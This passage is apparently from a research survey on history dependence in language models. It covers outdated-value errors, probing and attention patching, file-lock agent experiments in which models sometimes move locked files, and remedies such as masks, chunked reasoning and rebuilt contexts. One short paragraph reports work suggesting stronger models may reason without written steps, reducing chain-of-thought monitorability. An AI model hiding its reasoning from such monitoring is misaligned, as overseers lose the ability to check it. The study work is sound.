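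Exact scores also don't measure how much of the state a model gets right. After 64 events, GPT-5.6 Sol's grids had 82% of their cells right on average, compared with 51% for a copy of the starting grid. Claude 5 Sonnet's low score at that length came mostly from invalid or empty answers rather than incorrect grids.

### Choosing an outdated value

Other CICM tasks need no calculation because the current value appears in the text. The model only has to choose it over earlier values of the same variable. In one task, a list of assignments gives a variable several values in turn, among unrelated lines. Qwen2.5-7B always answered correctly when the list gave the variable only one value, but with eight earlier values its accuracy was 51% for lists of 20 lines and 38% for lists of 80. Across all tests of this kind, 331 of the model's 333 errors were earlier values of the right variable. Labeling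 errors this way is informative here because the lists also contained many other numbers that the model could have given.

A test on dialogues about personal preferences varied only where an old preference was mentioned again. The mention described the preference as no longer current, and the researchers placed it either near the question or further back by swapping it with an unrelated exchange. Both versions contain the same messages and describe the same current preferences, so any consistent difference in their answer rates is history dependence. Moving the mention closer to the question raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate of outdated answers from 15% to 37%. GPT-4o gave no outdated answers in either version.

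Newer models rarely make this kind of error. In conversations with 256 earlier values, GPT-4o gave an outdated value in 32 of 36 cases, even when it could write a sentence of reasoning first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 correctly.

Guo and colleagues also wrote booking and scheduling problems in which the requirements changed over as many as 96 instructions. Four recent reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, each chose the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 prompts that included the full history. The remaining responses were cut off, missing or in an invalid format, and none clearly chose a worse action. Models like these have much less trouble with a transcript that contains many superseded instructions than with one that requires a long chain of dependent steps.

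### How old values win in smaller models

When a smaller model gives an outdated answer, it may have lost the current value, or it may have retained the value but failed to choose it. The researchers trained a linear probe to identify the current preference from 21 possible values, using the final-layer activations of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B at the point where each model begins its answer. On dialogues where the model gave an outdated answer, the probe assigned the current value an average probability of 85% in Qwen and 82% in Llama. Probes trained on shuffled labels assigned it 3% to 6%.

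The current value was therefore readable but did not determine the answer. After adjusting for length, it was about seven percentage points less readable in these cases than when the models answered correctly.

Attention offers a possible explanation. In a simplified one-layer model, Guo and colleagues assume that the chance of copying a value equals the attention it receives. If the current value's attention score exceeds that of each of k old values by a, its share of the attention on all these values is

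e^a / (e^a + k).

For a = 2, the current value gets 88% of this attention when there is one old value, 48% when there are eight and 10% when there are 64. Its score does not change, but eight or more old values together outweigh it.

The measurements partly fit this account. When Qwen gave an outdated answer, the old values' share of attention was 19 percentage points higher than when it answered correctly. In Llama, the difference was about one point and could be zero. In five models, conflicting updates shifted attention towards old values compared with prompts of the same length without a conflict. But this shift also occurred when the models answered correctly, so the shift alone isn't enough to cause an error.

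To look for a cause, the researchers took 120 lists on which Qwen2.5-7B had failed and changed the variable names in the earlier assignments. The numbers, their positions and the correct answer stayed the same, but the model now succeeded. They then copied parts of the network's activity from the successful run into the failed one and measured how much of the gap between the scores for the current and old values this restored.

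| Part copied from the successful run | Difference restored |
|---|---|
| Activations in early and middle layers | −0.5% |
| Activations in late layers | 78.1% |
| Keys of the old assignments | 49.2% |
| Key of the current assignment | −21.3% |

Changing the old assignments' keys, which affect how much attention those assignments get, restored about half of the difference, while changing the current assignment's key made the error worse. These results support the idea that old values compete for attention and the current value hasn't disappeared.

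In Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, removing the attention heads that most favoured old values corrected 38% of errors on new examples, compared with 9% for randomly chosen heads. Later text can also undo a correct choice. Replacing the key of the latest update with one from a successful run prevented 93% of the errors when the question came immediately afterwards, but only 9% when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came first.

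### Redirecting attention to the current value

If attention to old values causes the errors, changing that attention should correct them. The researchers added β to the attention scores at the current value's position and subtracted β at the old values' positions, in selected heads and only at the end of the prompt. This multiplies the ratio of attention on the current value to attention on the old ones by e^(2β). In the main version, they chose β separately for each prompt to raise the ratio to a target.

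The researchers compared this with a reminder, a message just before the question that stated the current value. The table gives accuracy on preference dialogues that they hadn't used to choose the heads.

| Model | Unchanged | Attention redirected | Reminder added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16% | 95% | 99% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28% | 93% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 89% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 5% | 81% | 98% |
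| Gemma-2-9B | 47% | 92% | 83% |

Redirecting attention preserved at least 98% of the answers that were already right. Doing the same at random positions changed almost nothing, and using random heads did not help on average. A simpler version with one fixed β raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 38% to 69% but barely helped Qwen2.5-14B. The results are good evidence that attention affects which value the models choose. The method isn't a practical repair, though, because a program written for these dialogues first has to find the current value, and it could return that value as the answer.

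The problem is less severe than the low scores for the unchanged models suggest. In half of the dialogues, the user later mentions still thinking about the old preference, which a reader could take as a change of mind. Rewording that message to make clear that the preference was out of date raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on those dialogues from 12% to 63%, and GPT-4o's from 80% to 99%.

The reminder states a single current value and is added to the transcript instead of replacing it. It almost eliminated the problem for Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B. Llama-3.1-8B still answered about a third of the questions wrong with the correct value stated just before them, so a statement of the current state may not be enough for some models while the old record remains in the context.

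## Whether written reasoning makes actions follow the current state

A model that reasons in writing before it answers can work through a transcript event by event and write down each new state, which eases the limit that its depth places on tracking the state. If the model recomputes the state this way at each step, earlier mistakes and outdated values should influence it less. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, wrong totals in the transcript did not affect the models that reasoned first. But the reasoning may arrive at the wrong state, or the model's action may not follow its reasoning.

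### Reasoning text as an external record

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, point out that only the growing text passes from one step of generation to the next. The software stores intermediate vectors for earlier tokens only to save time, since the model could recompute them from the text. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard. The person can add one word every ten seconds but loses all memory of the work after each word, and so can continue only from what is on the board.

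They call the whole text the state, although strictly it is still a history. Written reasoning can help because it gathers the facts that make up the state into one recent passage.

Written reasoning can make a model's actions follow the current state without explaining how the model reached its answer. Suppose a program computes each number in the series 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 from the earlier ones, but adds 10 to every number it stores and subtracts 10 when it reads one back. The stored list 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 would mislead a reader, but the program would still correctly compute 42. To find out whether a model's actions depend on what its reasoning appears to mean, researchers therefore have to change the text and see what the model does.

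### Files whose locks change

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, did this with agents that manage three log files and a report. Each file is locked or unlocked, and is in either a working folder or an archive. The agent must archive every unlocked log file, never touch a locked file, and finish with the report locked. It issues one command per turn for up to eight turns.

The first observation lists every lock. After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job reverses the lock on a random file and reports the file's name but not the new value. To work out a lock, the agent must take the last value shown in the transcript and reverse it if an odd number of toggles followed. For example, if beta.log starts locked and jobs toggle it after the second and sixth commands, it is unlocked in between and locked at the end. The transcript always contains enough information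 to do this, and a simple program that replays it gets every lock right.

Reasoning could help by giving the agent more computation before a decision and by leaving notes for later decisions. To separate these effects, the researchers varied whether the agent reasoned before each command and how much of its earlier replies stayed in the prompt. Earlier observations and commands always stayed in the prompt.

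Developers differ on whether to keep a model's reasoning from earlier turns. The standard chat format for the two models in this study, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, removes it after each turn. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on a family of models for agents, recommends keeping it so that the model can build on its earlier analysis.

A violation is an attempt to move or delete a locked file that is still in the working folder. The table gives violations as a share of all attempts to move or delete files in that folder.

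| Reasons before each command | Kept from earlier replies | Qwen3-8B, 8 turns | Qwen3.5-9B, 8 turns | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Commands | 22.8% | 15.2% | 28.5% |
| Yes | Commands | 1.9% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Yes | Commands and short notes | 2.3% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Yes | Everything, including reasoning | 1.4% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

For Qwen3-8B in eight-turn episodes, reasoning before each command lowered the rate by 20.9 percentage points. Also keeping the old reasoning lowered it by a further 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. In sixteen-turn episodes with seven toggles, the two reductions were 24.0 and 2.8 points. The researchers did not test what makes old reasoning more useful in longer episodes.

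With reasoning, Qwen3-8B committed fewer violations even though it archived more log files, about 1.4 per episode compared with 0.8 without reasoning. Reasoning reduced violations in Qwen3 models of every size tested, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, although the reduction at 14 billion was only 11.5 points.

Keeping old reasoning helped more when the agent didn't reason afresh. On 400 saved decisions per model, it reduced violations from 5.25 to 1.25 per 100 decisions for Qwen3-8B, and from 9.75 to 1.25 for Qwen3.5-9B. Part of the reduction came from moving fewer files. Qwen3.5-9B made 24 safe moves of log files with old reasoning alone, compared with 67 with fresh reasoning alone.

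The 20.9-point gain from written reasoning is not all due to better state tracking. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B committed 112 violations on log files. In 106 of them, the transcript had last described the file as locked and no job had toggled the lock since. When asked about such unchanged locks, the model nearly always answered correctly. Most of the violations therefore came from failing to apply the rule to a lock whose state was easy to find, and only a few came from missing a toggle.

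### A note that goes out of date

To isolate the effect of a toggle, Mouseli and Moayedi looked for points where the agent had correctly written, for example, "beta.log is unlocked", and nothing had since checked or changed that lock. They then gave the agent an observation in which either nothing happened to the file or a job toggled its lock, leaving the file locked and the note wrong. A good agent should respond differently to these two histories because they end in different states.

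The table shows how many times Qwen3-8B moved the file in 75 such cases.

| What the agent had | No toggle, file unlocked | Toggle, file locked |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the note nor fresh reasoning | 10 | 10 |
| The note only | 36 | 31 |
| Fresh reasoning only | 36 | 19 |
| The note and fresh reasoning | 52 | 21 |

With only the note, the agent moved the newly locked file in 31 cases, almost as often as when the file was still unlocked. The announcement that the file was locked was the latest item in its context, but the agent acted as if the note were still true. Without the note, it moved the locked file only 10 times, so keeping the note made the error more frequent. With both the note and fresh reasoning, locking the file reduced the number of moves from 52 to 21.

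The researchers measured the response as the change in the share of cases where the agent moved the file, with changes in the right direction counted as positive. The response was (36 − 31)/75 ≈ 0.07 with the note alone and (52 − 21)/75 ≈ 0.41 with fresh reasoning. When they included 75 cases where the toggle unlocked a file, the averages were 0.07 and 0.33. An agent can score below 1 without making a mistake, because it may have something else useful to do, but moving a locked file is always a mistake.

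Qwen3.5-9B handled these cases better. It moved the newly locked file 17 times when it had only the note, and once when it also had fresh reasoning. In 36 cases it used a turn to check the lock instead.

Qwen3-8B's 21 remaining errors all occurred among the 64 cases where a job had also toggled the same file earlier in the episode, and none occurred in the 11 cases without an earlier toggle. In each error, the model's reasoning concluded that the file was unlocked. The earlier toggle should have made no difference, because in all 75 cases the agent's last note correctly described the file as unlocked and exactly one toggle followed. This looks like history dependence that persists despite written reasoning, although the group without an earlier toggle is small and the two groups may differ in other ways.

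The model may have confused the new announcement with the earlier one because their wording was identical. To test this, the researchers labeled each announcement with the command it followed and added a line to the instructions explaining that each announcement was a separate event. In a new run, unsafe moves fell from 26 without labels to 13 with them, and the whole reduction came from cases with an earlier toggle. The labels had no clear effect when the agent didn't reason.

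### Swapping reasoning between histories

To test whether the action depends on the content of the reasoning or only on the extra computation, the researchers took 400 saved prompts per model and placed different texts before the command. The table shows violations out of attempts.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 | 21 of 52 |
| Dots, as many as the tokens in its own reasoning | 27 of 58 | 21 of 53 |
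| Reasoning from a different episode | 23 of 28 | 10 of 25 |
| A correct table of locks and locations | 32 of 101 | 20 of 128 |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 | 2 of 46 |

The dots made little difference, so extra tokens alone don't explain the benefit of written reasoning. A correct table of the current state, shown alongside the transcript, lowered the share of attempted moves that were violations. But the agents attempted many more moves, so the number of violations did not clearly fall. They often moved files that the table listed as locked. For these models, reading the correct state just before acting was much less effective than reasoning about what to do.

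Mouseli and Moayedi then made pairs of prompts that differed only in the initial lock state of one log file, which was not mentioned again in the episode. They had the model write its reasoning for each version and swapped the two texts. The inserted text describes a different state from the one in the transcript, unlike in a history transplant.

With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the unlocked file in 45 of 114 pairs and never moved the locked one. When the locked version contained the reasoning written for the unlocked version, the model moved the locked file in 43 pairs. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 41 of 104 pairs, the same number as when the file was unlocked. Changing the starting lock in the transcript while keeping the reasoning fixed changed the outcome in at most two pairs.

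The action apparently follows the plan in the reasoning more than the facts listed there. When the researchers reversed only the explicit statements about the file's lock, the model's decision about moving the file changed in just one pair. One edited text listed alpha.log as unlocked but still contained a plan not to touch it, and the model left it alone.

In these tests, the transcript affected the action mainly through the written reasoning. That reasoning protects the action from outdated values only if it is correct. If an earlier event leads the model to write a wrong conclusion, the action will usually follow that conclusion.

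### The same lock with and without a toggle

None of these experiments swaps two histories that lead to the same state. But the researchers made a second set of pairs in which the opening line gave one lock value and a single toggle then reversed it. Comparing these with pairs in which the lock never changed roughly tests whether only the current lock value matters. The table shows how often each model moved the file.

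| Current lock | Qwen3-8B, direct | Qwen3-8B, reasoning | Qwen3.5-9B, direct | Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked from the start | 18% | 48% | 34% | 52% |
| Unlocked by a toggle | 3% | 30% | 4% | 4% |
| Locked from the start | 5% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Locked by a toggle | 14% | 3% | 32% | 2% |

After a toggle, the agents that acted without reasoning moved locked files more often than unlocked ones, so they were following the outdated opening line. Reasoning removed most of the unsafe moves in both models. It also made Qwen3-8B, but not Qwen3.5-9B, much more likely to move a file that a toggle had unlocked.

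If the models responded only to the current lock, the first two rows would be similar, and so would the last two. With reasoning, the last two rows are close, but the first two still differ a lot. The comparison isn't exact, because the prompts with a toggle come from different episodes or turns, where another command may have been more useful, but this seems unlikely to explain all of the drop from 52% to 4% in Qwen3.5-9B.

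Qwen3-8B showed a similar bias when the researchers asked it only whether a file was locked. Without reasoning, its answers had an AUROC of 0.99 when the last stated value was still current. When an odd number of toggles had made that value outdated, the AUROC fell to 0.28, which is below chance, so the answers favoured the old value. Reasoning raised the AUROC for outdated values to 0.77, still well below 0.99.

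### Transplanting a count or a set of locations

The swap experiments change the text that the model reads. Editing the model's activations leaves that text unchanged, so if the model then reasons in writing, it may either continue from the edited activations or go back to the text.

Dai and Fan (2026) first tried this on counting identical items in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*. Suppose one sequence contains 20 items and another 30. The researchers copy the activations at the last few items of the longer sequence into the last few positions of the shorter one, then add five items to the shorter one and ask for the total. The text now contains 25 items, but a model that continues from the copied activations will answer 35.

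This exact shift occurred in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for gemma-4-26b and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b. Copying a model's own activations back into place changed nothing. In gpt-oss-20b, copying the activations of eight items produced the shift, but copying those of one, two or four had no effect. These models seem to carry a running count forward in the activations of recent items, unlike the models in the box experiments, which gathered the operations only when they reached the question.

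Dai and Fan then used the same method on gemma-4-26b with objects that swap places. They wrote two histories of two swaps that differed only in the first swap, so the objects ended up in different places. They copied activations from one history into the other only at the line describing the second swap, which had the same text in both. When the model answered at once, it gave the location from the other history in 28% to 59% of questions, depending on the number of objects and the kind of change, compared with 13% to 39% after a sham edit that put back the model's own activations. After the real edit, the model still reported the original first swap correctly every time, so the edit had changed the tracked locations without changing what the model could read about the events.

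The researchers chose 40 histories in which the edit had changed the answer and repeated the edit with written reasoning turned on. The model gave the correct location in 38 of the 39 replies that finished. It restated the starting locations and applied both swaps in order, so it had rebuilt the state from the text. This is the most direct evidence that written reasoning can override a wrong internal state, but it comes from one model and very short histories.

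### Why reasoning helps less with counting

Dai and Fan measured the longest sequence that a model usually counts exactly. Across 205 models, the median was 50 items and the highest was 627. In 77 models tested with reasoning on and off, the median change in this length was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens.

Reasoning helped much more with swaps than with counting. In 12 of 13 models tested with and without reasoning, it increased the number of swaps the model could follow, by a median factor of 4.6. For counting, the factor in the same models was 1.07. The factor of 4.6 is imprecise because several of the results with reasoning are lower bounds or uncertain estimates, but the difference between the two tasks is large.

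The likely reason is that a written note is useful only if the model can tell which part of the text it covers. After the second of five swaps, a model can write "after swapping B and C, red is in C" and then look for the line after that swap. If it writes "20 so far" while counting identical items, nothing in the text marks where the twentieth item ends, so the model can read the subtotal at the next step but may not be able to find where to continue.

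Written counting is difficult but not impossible. Reasoning raised the counting limit by 64% and 113% in the two gpt-oss models, which recounted the sequence and wrote subtotals. It lowered gemma-4-26b's limit by 40% because the model kept recounting in groups until it ran out of tokens.

The same explanation fits Qwen3-8B's errors with repeated toggles. Two announcements about the same file had identical wording, like two items in a count, and the labels gave the model a way to tell them apart. The announcements also had different commands and replies around them, which may be why the model often succeeded even without labels.

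### Longer histories and stronger models

The file-lock agents could reread their whole history at every turn because it was short. Recomputing the state takes more work as the history grows, and much stronger reasoning models still fail on logs of 2,048 operations. Old reasoning may also matter more when the software removes or summarises earlier observations, which it never did in Mouseli and Moayedi's experiments.

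Stronger models may also need less written reasoning to track a state. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better reasoning without written steps to some changes in architecture and to lower perplexity (better text prediction) after pretraining. On the forum LessWrong, draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence of the same link and adds that looped transformers, which run the same layers more than once, may further improve reasoning without written steps. Looping would also give a network more steps in which to update a state internally.

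If so, the large gap between agents that reason and agents that act directly may shrink in stronger models. Their actions may also depend less on the written text, so swapping that text might have less effect than it did in Qwen3-8B. But solving problems without writing doesn't show whether the hidden computation uses the current state or cues from the path that led to it.

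## Ways to make predictions depend on the state

Developers can reduce history dependence by restricting what the network reads, changing what training rewards, or changing the text the surrounding software gives the model. Some of these methods guarantee much more than others.

| Remedy | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask that hides earlier steps | Identical predictions after any two histories that end in the same state text | Training with the mask, on records that restate the relevant facts at every step |
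| Training and running on single states | The same | Software that can write out the state |
| Extra training objectives | At the lowest possible loss, activations that are enough to predict the future | More computation in training, and traces of the path may remain |
| Reasoning in chunks | No dependence on text older than the part carried over | Loss of any fact that the carried text omits |
| Context rebuilt by a program | Identical inputs whenever the program produces the same text | A suitable program for each kind of task |
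| Summaries or notes written by the model | Nothing | Omitted or invented facts, and often extra calls to the model |

### A mask that hides earlier steps

Phua and colleagues changed the attention in their small search model so that no step can read an earlier one, a method they call Selective State Attention. The input consists of the problem, a block of text for each step, and 32 learned "slot" tokens that act as extra memory about the problem. The mask has three rules:

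- tokens in the problem attend to earlier tokens in the problem and to the slots;
- slots attend to the problem and to each other;
- tokens in a step attend to the problem, the slots and earlier tokens in the same step, but never to another step.

The mask adds no parameters and leaves the training data and the loss unchanged.

Predictions can't depend on earlier steps if each step can read only the problem, the slots and its own tokens, and the problem and slots can't read the steps. Before the first layer, the vector at each position depends only on its token and its position number. The first layer combines a token's vector with vectors from the problem, the slots and the token's own step. None of these contains anything from an earlier step, so neither does the result, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer. If the problem or the slots could read the steps, information from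 an earlier step could reach the current step through them. A mask that let each step read only the previous one wouldn't keep out information from earlier steps, because after one layer the previous step's vectors would already contain information from the step before it.

Position numbers could still reveal something about the history if they continued through the record, because the same state description would get higher numbers late in a search than early on. Phua and colleagues therefore restart the numbering at each step. With both changes, the model assigns exactly the same probabilities after two histories with the same state text. The researchers confirmed this on the same 28,420 history swaps they had used to test the ordinary model.

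The masked model was consistent, but not more accurate on every measure. On the benchmark of 1,314 search states, its AUROC was 0.904 both with and without the history, compared with 0.944 for the ordinary model with the history. It backtracked in 9.2% of the states where it should have continued, about three times the ordinary model's rate. When the software rebuilt the input at each step, however, the masked model solved 93.4% of puzzles, while the ordinary model solved 4.8%. The masked model's solve rate is roughly what would be expected for its error rate, based on the experiment with reversed verdicts.

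### Why the full record still lowered the score

The masked model solved only 28.9% of puzzles when its input included the full record. The mask blocks access to the earlier steps, so their contents can't explain the low score. Phua and colleagues attribute it to position numbers, which in a long record can exceed the range used in training.

Their other results suggest that the token limit matters more. With the full record, 70.3% of runs reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, and only 0.8% neither reached it nor solved the puzzle. The masked model typically made about 30 decisions with the full record, while the small network that solves nearly every puzzle made about 95. In graph colouring, raising the limit from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens increased the masked model's solve rate from 69.5% to 97%, but restarting the position numbers did not improve it. In the padding test, the model nearly always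 made the same choice even when the position numbers kept increasing.

Rebuilding the input avoids the problem because the input stays at about 1,300 tokens throughout the search. Old steps don't help a masked model, but they still count toward its token limit. If the position numbers restart, software can delete those steps without changing any prediction.

### Each step must state the relevant facts

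The mask also prevents the model from finding a missing fact earlier in the record. To measure how much this matters, Phua and colleagues trained masked and ordinary models on three kinds of state description. The first listed every open variable and whether the clauses had forced it to be true, forced it to be false or left it free. The second listed the simplified clauses, from which a reader could work out the same facts. The third gave only the names of the open variables.

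| State description | Masked, full record | Masked, rebuilt input | Ordinary, full record | Ordinary, rebuilt input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables and their status | 28.9% | 93.4% | 16.5% | 4.8% |
| Simplified clauses | 4.7% | 4.7% | 19.8% | 4.1% |
| Variable names only | 4.7% | not tested | 18.2% | not tested |

The mask worked only with the first description. With the other two, it made results worse, probably because the ordinary model could recover some facts from earlier steps. The failure with simplified clauses also shows that this model needed the facts in a form it could use directly, not just text from which the state could be derived.

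### Weaker ways to discourage use of the history

Phua and colleagues also tried to make models ignore the history without using a mask. They trained each of the models below on the same 5,000 solver records.

| Training method | Solved, full record | Solved, rebuilt input |
|---|---|---|
| Delete each earlier step with probability ½ | 24.8% | 3.8% |
| Keep only the last three steps | 5.3% | 3.2% |
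| Remove the history | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Use a recurrent network (LSTM) | 6.8% | 3.1% |

Randomly deleting steps slightly improved performance with the full record, but none of these methods produced a model that could work from the current state. The result for removed histories is surprising because a transformer trained on 5,000 separate states, also without histories, solved 69.3%. The layout of the training examples may explain the difference.

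Another version added a contrastive penalty, which discourages a model from responding differently to the same state when the histories differ. Its AUROC was almost the same with the history (0.863) as without it (0.865). But at the benchmark's cutoff of 0.5, it missed every contradiction because it hardly ever gave backtracking a high probability. A model that never backtracks is perfectly consistent, so it could pass for a good verifier if testers measure only the gap between results with and without the history.

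Phua and colleagues overstate the result when they call this model a constant predictor, since a constant predictor would have an AUROC of 0.5. The penalised model still tended to give a higher backtracking probability to states with contradictions, so a lower cutoff might have detected some of them. The masked model had a similar problem with graph colouring, where it missed 96.5% of contradictions at the same cutoff despite an AUROC of 1.000.

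### Training on single states

Phua and colleagues argue that a model can learn to judge the state only if it cannot read earlier steps. But in their own comparison, the ordinary transformer trained on 100,000 single states from the same 5,000 records did almost exactly as well (93.0%) without a mask. The models that Yuan and Xie trained by reinforcement learning on current states alone also did well without a special mask. The claim therefore applies only to learning from full records, and even there only to the alternatives tested.

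Good results with the full record may not require complete isolation either. With a mask that let each step read the problem and a limited amount of recent text, the model solved 28.2% of puzzles, nearly the same as the 28.9% it solved with the full mask. The gap was larger on harder random puzzles, at 21.4% versus 25.6%.

The choice between a mask and single states depends mostly on convenience. A record averages about 30 decisions. The mask lets a model learn from all of them in one pass, while separate examples repeat the problem for each decision but work with any standard transformer. Developers also can't expect to add a mask to a model after training. When Phua and colleagues trained a model with one version of the mask and ran it with a stricter version that also hid the problem, its solve rate was 10.5%, compared with 59.0% under its training mask.

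### Training objectives for a sufficient state

Both methods require someone to write out the state. Other researchers have changed the training objective so that the network has to form a sufficient state itself.

*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) describes a model that reads a text from both ends. A forward network turns the beginning of the text, x₁ to x_t, into a vector F, and a backward network does the same for a passage at the end. From the two vectors, the model must predict the token after the beginning and the token before the ending. For texts that end at position T, the probability of the whole future given F is

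Pr(x_T | F) · Pr(x_{T−1} | F, x_T) · … · Pr(x_{t+1} | F, x_{t+2}, …, x_T).

The model is trained to predict the previous token, and each factor is one of these predictions. If the model gets all of them right, F contains all the information in the history about the future.

The paper tests this on star graphs, in which several paths lead out from a central node. The model has to write the path to a given goal. Once the first step is known, each later one follows from the list of connections, so an ordinary model can learn the easy steps and guess the first. Predicting backwards from the goal makes the model learn which path leads there. Without the previous-token objective or the backward network, performance fell to the level of random guessing among the valid paths.

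*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* uses a simpler addition. The network must predict its own next hidden vector h_{t+1} from its current vector h_t and the next token. If h_t gives the correct probabilities for the next token, and h_t together with that token gives h_{t+1}, then one can generate all later tokens from h_t by repeating these two steps, without looking at the history again.

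Both objectives reward a vector for containing enough information, but neither requires it to leave out the path, so two histories with the same future may still produce different vectors. This may be why the next-latent model that Beckmann and colleagues tested on taxi routes scored only slightly higher on compression than the ordinary random-walk model.

### Reasoning in chunks

A reasoning model can also write its state out as text and then lose access to the work that produced it. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way with reinforcement learning. It reasons in chunks of up to 8,000 tokens. At the end of a chunk, the software clears the context and gives the model the question, the first hundred tokens of its reasoning and the last 4,000 tokens it wrote. Five chunks therefore allow

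8,000 + 4 × (8,000 − 4,000) = 24,000

tokens of reasoning. If the model wants to use an early result later, it has to repeat it before the old text disappears.

On three sets of competition mathematics problems, this model scored higher than one trained to reason for 24,000 tokens without interruption. It also kept improving when allowed to reason for up to 128,000 tokens, while the other model levelled off near its training length. With chunks of 2,000 tokens, accuracy was lower throughout training, though still higher than before it.

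Splitting the reasoning into chunks of fixed size mainly saves computation. Attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so the computation needed for a single long text grows with the square of its length, whereas with chunks it grows in proportion to the length. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training with an average of about 95,000 tokens of reasoning would take seven months on one H100 processor with chunks, compared with 27 months without them. At 24,000 tokens the saving was modest, with each training step taking 215 seconds instead of 248.5.

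Large models could often work this way without extra training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved 161 questions on a graduate-level science test with the resets and 159 without. Crosswords were harder, because the solver needs every word found so far and a reset deletes any that the model hasn't recently repeated.

The resets limit how far back the history can influence the model, but they don't make its predictions depend only on the state, because the last 4,000 tokens are themselves recent history. Two lines of reasoning can reach the same partial solution in different words, and the model may continue differently from each.

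### Rebuilding an agent's context

For large pretrained models, changing the attention mask is usually impractical. Phua and colleagues suggest, but did not test, clearing the context before each decision and rebuilding it from the current state. This requires clear boundaries between steps and a fixed format for the state.

Some agents already do something similar. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes software for long computer simulations. At each new phase, the software discards the messages and starts again from the current state and the plan for the current step. It keeps failed attempts in files, along with the reasons they failed.

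The closest test of the proposal comes from Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*. They used an unmodified GPT-5.6 Luna as an agent in text-based household tasks and science experiments. Before each decision, a short program calculates

s_t = φ(s_{t−1}, o_t, a_{t−1}),

where s_t is the new state description, o_t the latest observation and a_{t−1} the last action. The agent reads the task and s_t, but not its history. For a task that involves finding and moving an object, the program keeps the agent's location, the containers it has searched, what it is holding and the current phase of the task.

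A language model wrote and revised these programs in an evolutionary search, run separately for each kind of task. The researchers accepted a program if it kept at least 90% of the success rate achieved with the full history and needed less input than a simple starting program. The table gives results on new tasks.

| Task | Success, full history | Success, program's state | Change in input |
|---|---|---|---|
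| Pick up and place | 100% | 96% | −71% |
| Heat and place | 74% | 85% | −69% |
| Place two objects | 90% | 86% | −7% |
| Classify living things | 50% | 44% | −57% |
| Measure forces | 42% | 75% | +5% |

Over three runs of all ten kinds of task, the agents given the program's state succeeded 1.7 percentage points more often than the full-history agents, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.8 to +5.3. The large difference for forces was mostly chance, since the full-history agent's score on those tasks varied between 42% and 92%. Agents given an equally short piece of recent history scored 10 points lower than those given the program's state, so the choice of facts mattered as well as the length.

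These results show that an unmodified model can often work without its transcript, but not that the transcript was harmful. The full-history input averaged 260 to 561 tokens per step, far fewer than in the conversations and logs where snapshots helped so much. In the tasks about forces and two objects, the best program the search found still kept something close to a list of recent events.

Chittepu and colleagues also explain why equal success is weaker evidence than equal behaviour. They prove that the difference in success rates is at most the sum, over all steps, of the average total variation distance between the two agents' action probabilities. If that distance is 0.01 at each of 30 steps, success rates can differ by at most 30 percentage points. But two agents can succeed equally often by completely different routes. The researchers also didn't check that two histories leading to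 the same situation always produce the same s_t, so the program's text may still depend partly on the path.

### When a summary leaves something out

Writing a program for every task is a lot of work, so most agents let a language model summarise the history. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), most deployed agents then give the model only the shortened text, even if they keep the original in storage.

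In *State Design Matters*, Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026) replaced the history in the model's prompt with a summary of at most 25 tokens, which the model wrote after each action. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs, the prompt always included the current arrangement, so the model didn't need the history. Replacing it with a summary raised the average score of Qwen3-VL-32B from 0.81 to 0.98, where 1 means that every disk is on the goal peg.

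Results on other tasks were mixed. In a game where the agent has to collect and deliver a message, DeepSeek-R1-14B improved from 0.53 to a perfect score, but Llama-3.3-70B dropped from 0.28 to 0.22. On a door-opening task, Qwen3-VL-32B's success rate fell from 80% to 40%, though this could be chance because each condition had only ten runs.

A poor result may mean that the summary was bad or that the model couldn't act on a short description. To separate these explanations, the researchers reran the Hanoi puzzle, replacing the model's summary with an exact description of the state and the goal.

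| Model | Full history | Its own summary | Exact state |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Phi3-3.8B | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

The two larger models did best when given the exact state, so errors in their own summaries probably reduced the benefit. The smallest model couldn't use even a correct description. These models are all much less capable than current ones, and the study doesn't establish how often a leading model's summaries would contain such errors.

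A summary can replace history dependence with aliasing. Suppose an agent looks up the email addresses of three roommates to split a bill, and the summary records only that it found three roommates. The summary would be the same whatever the addresses were, so the agent responds identically to all those histories and its entanglement is zero. But it can't know where to send the last payment request, because the summary omits the address, which the transcript would have contained.

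Summaries can also contain invented facts. Wong and colleagues found summaries that reported picking up an object when the agent hadn't done so, and some agents then stopped because they treated the task as complete. A summary can still depend on the history, because the model may describe the same situation differently after two different paths. Its next action may then differ too, and nothing in the method prevents this.

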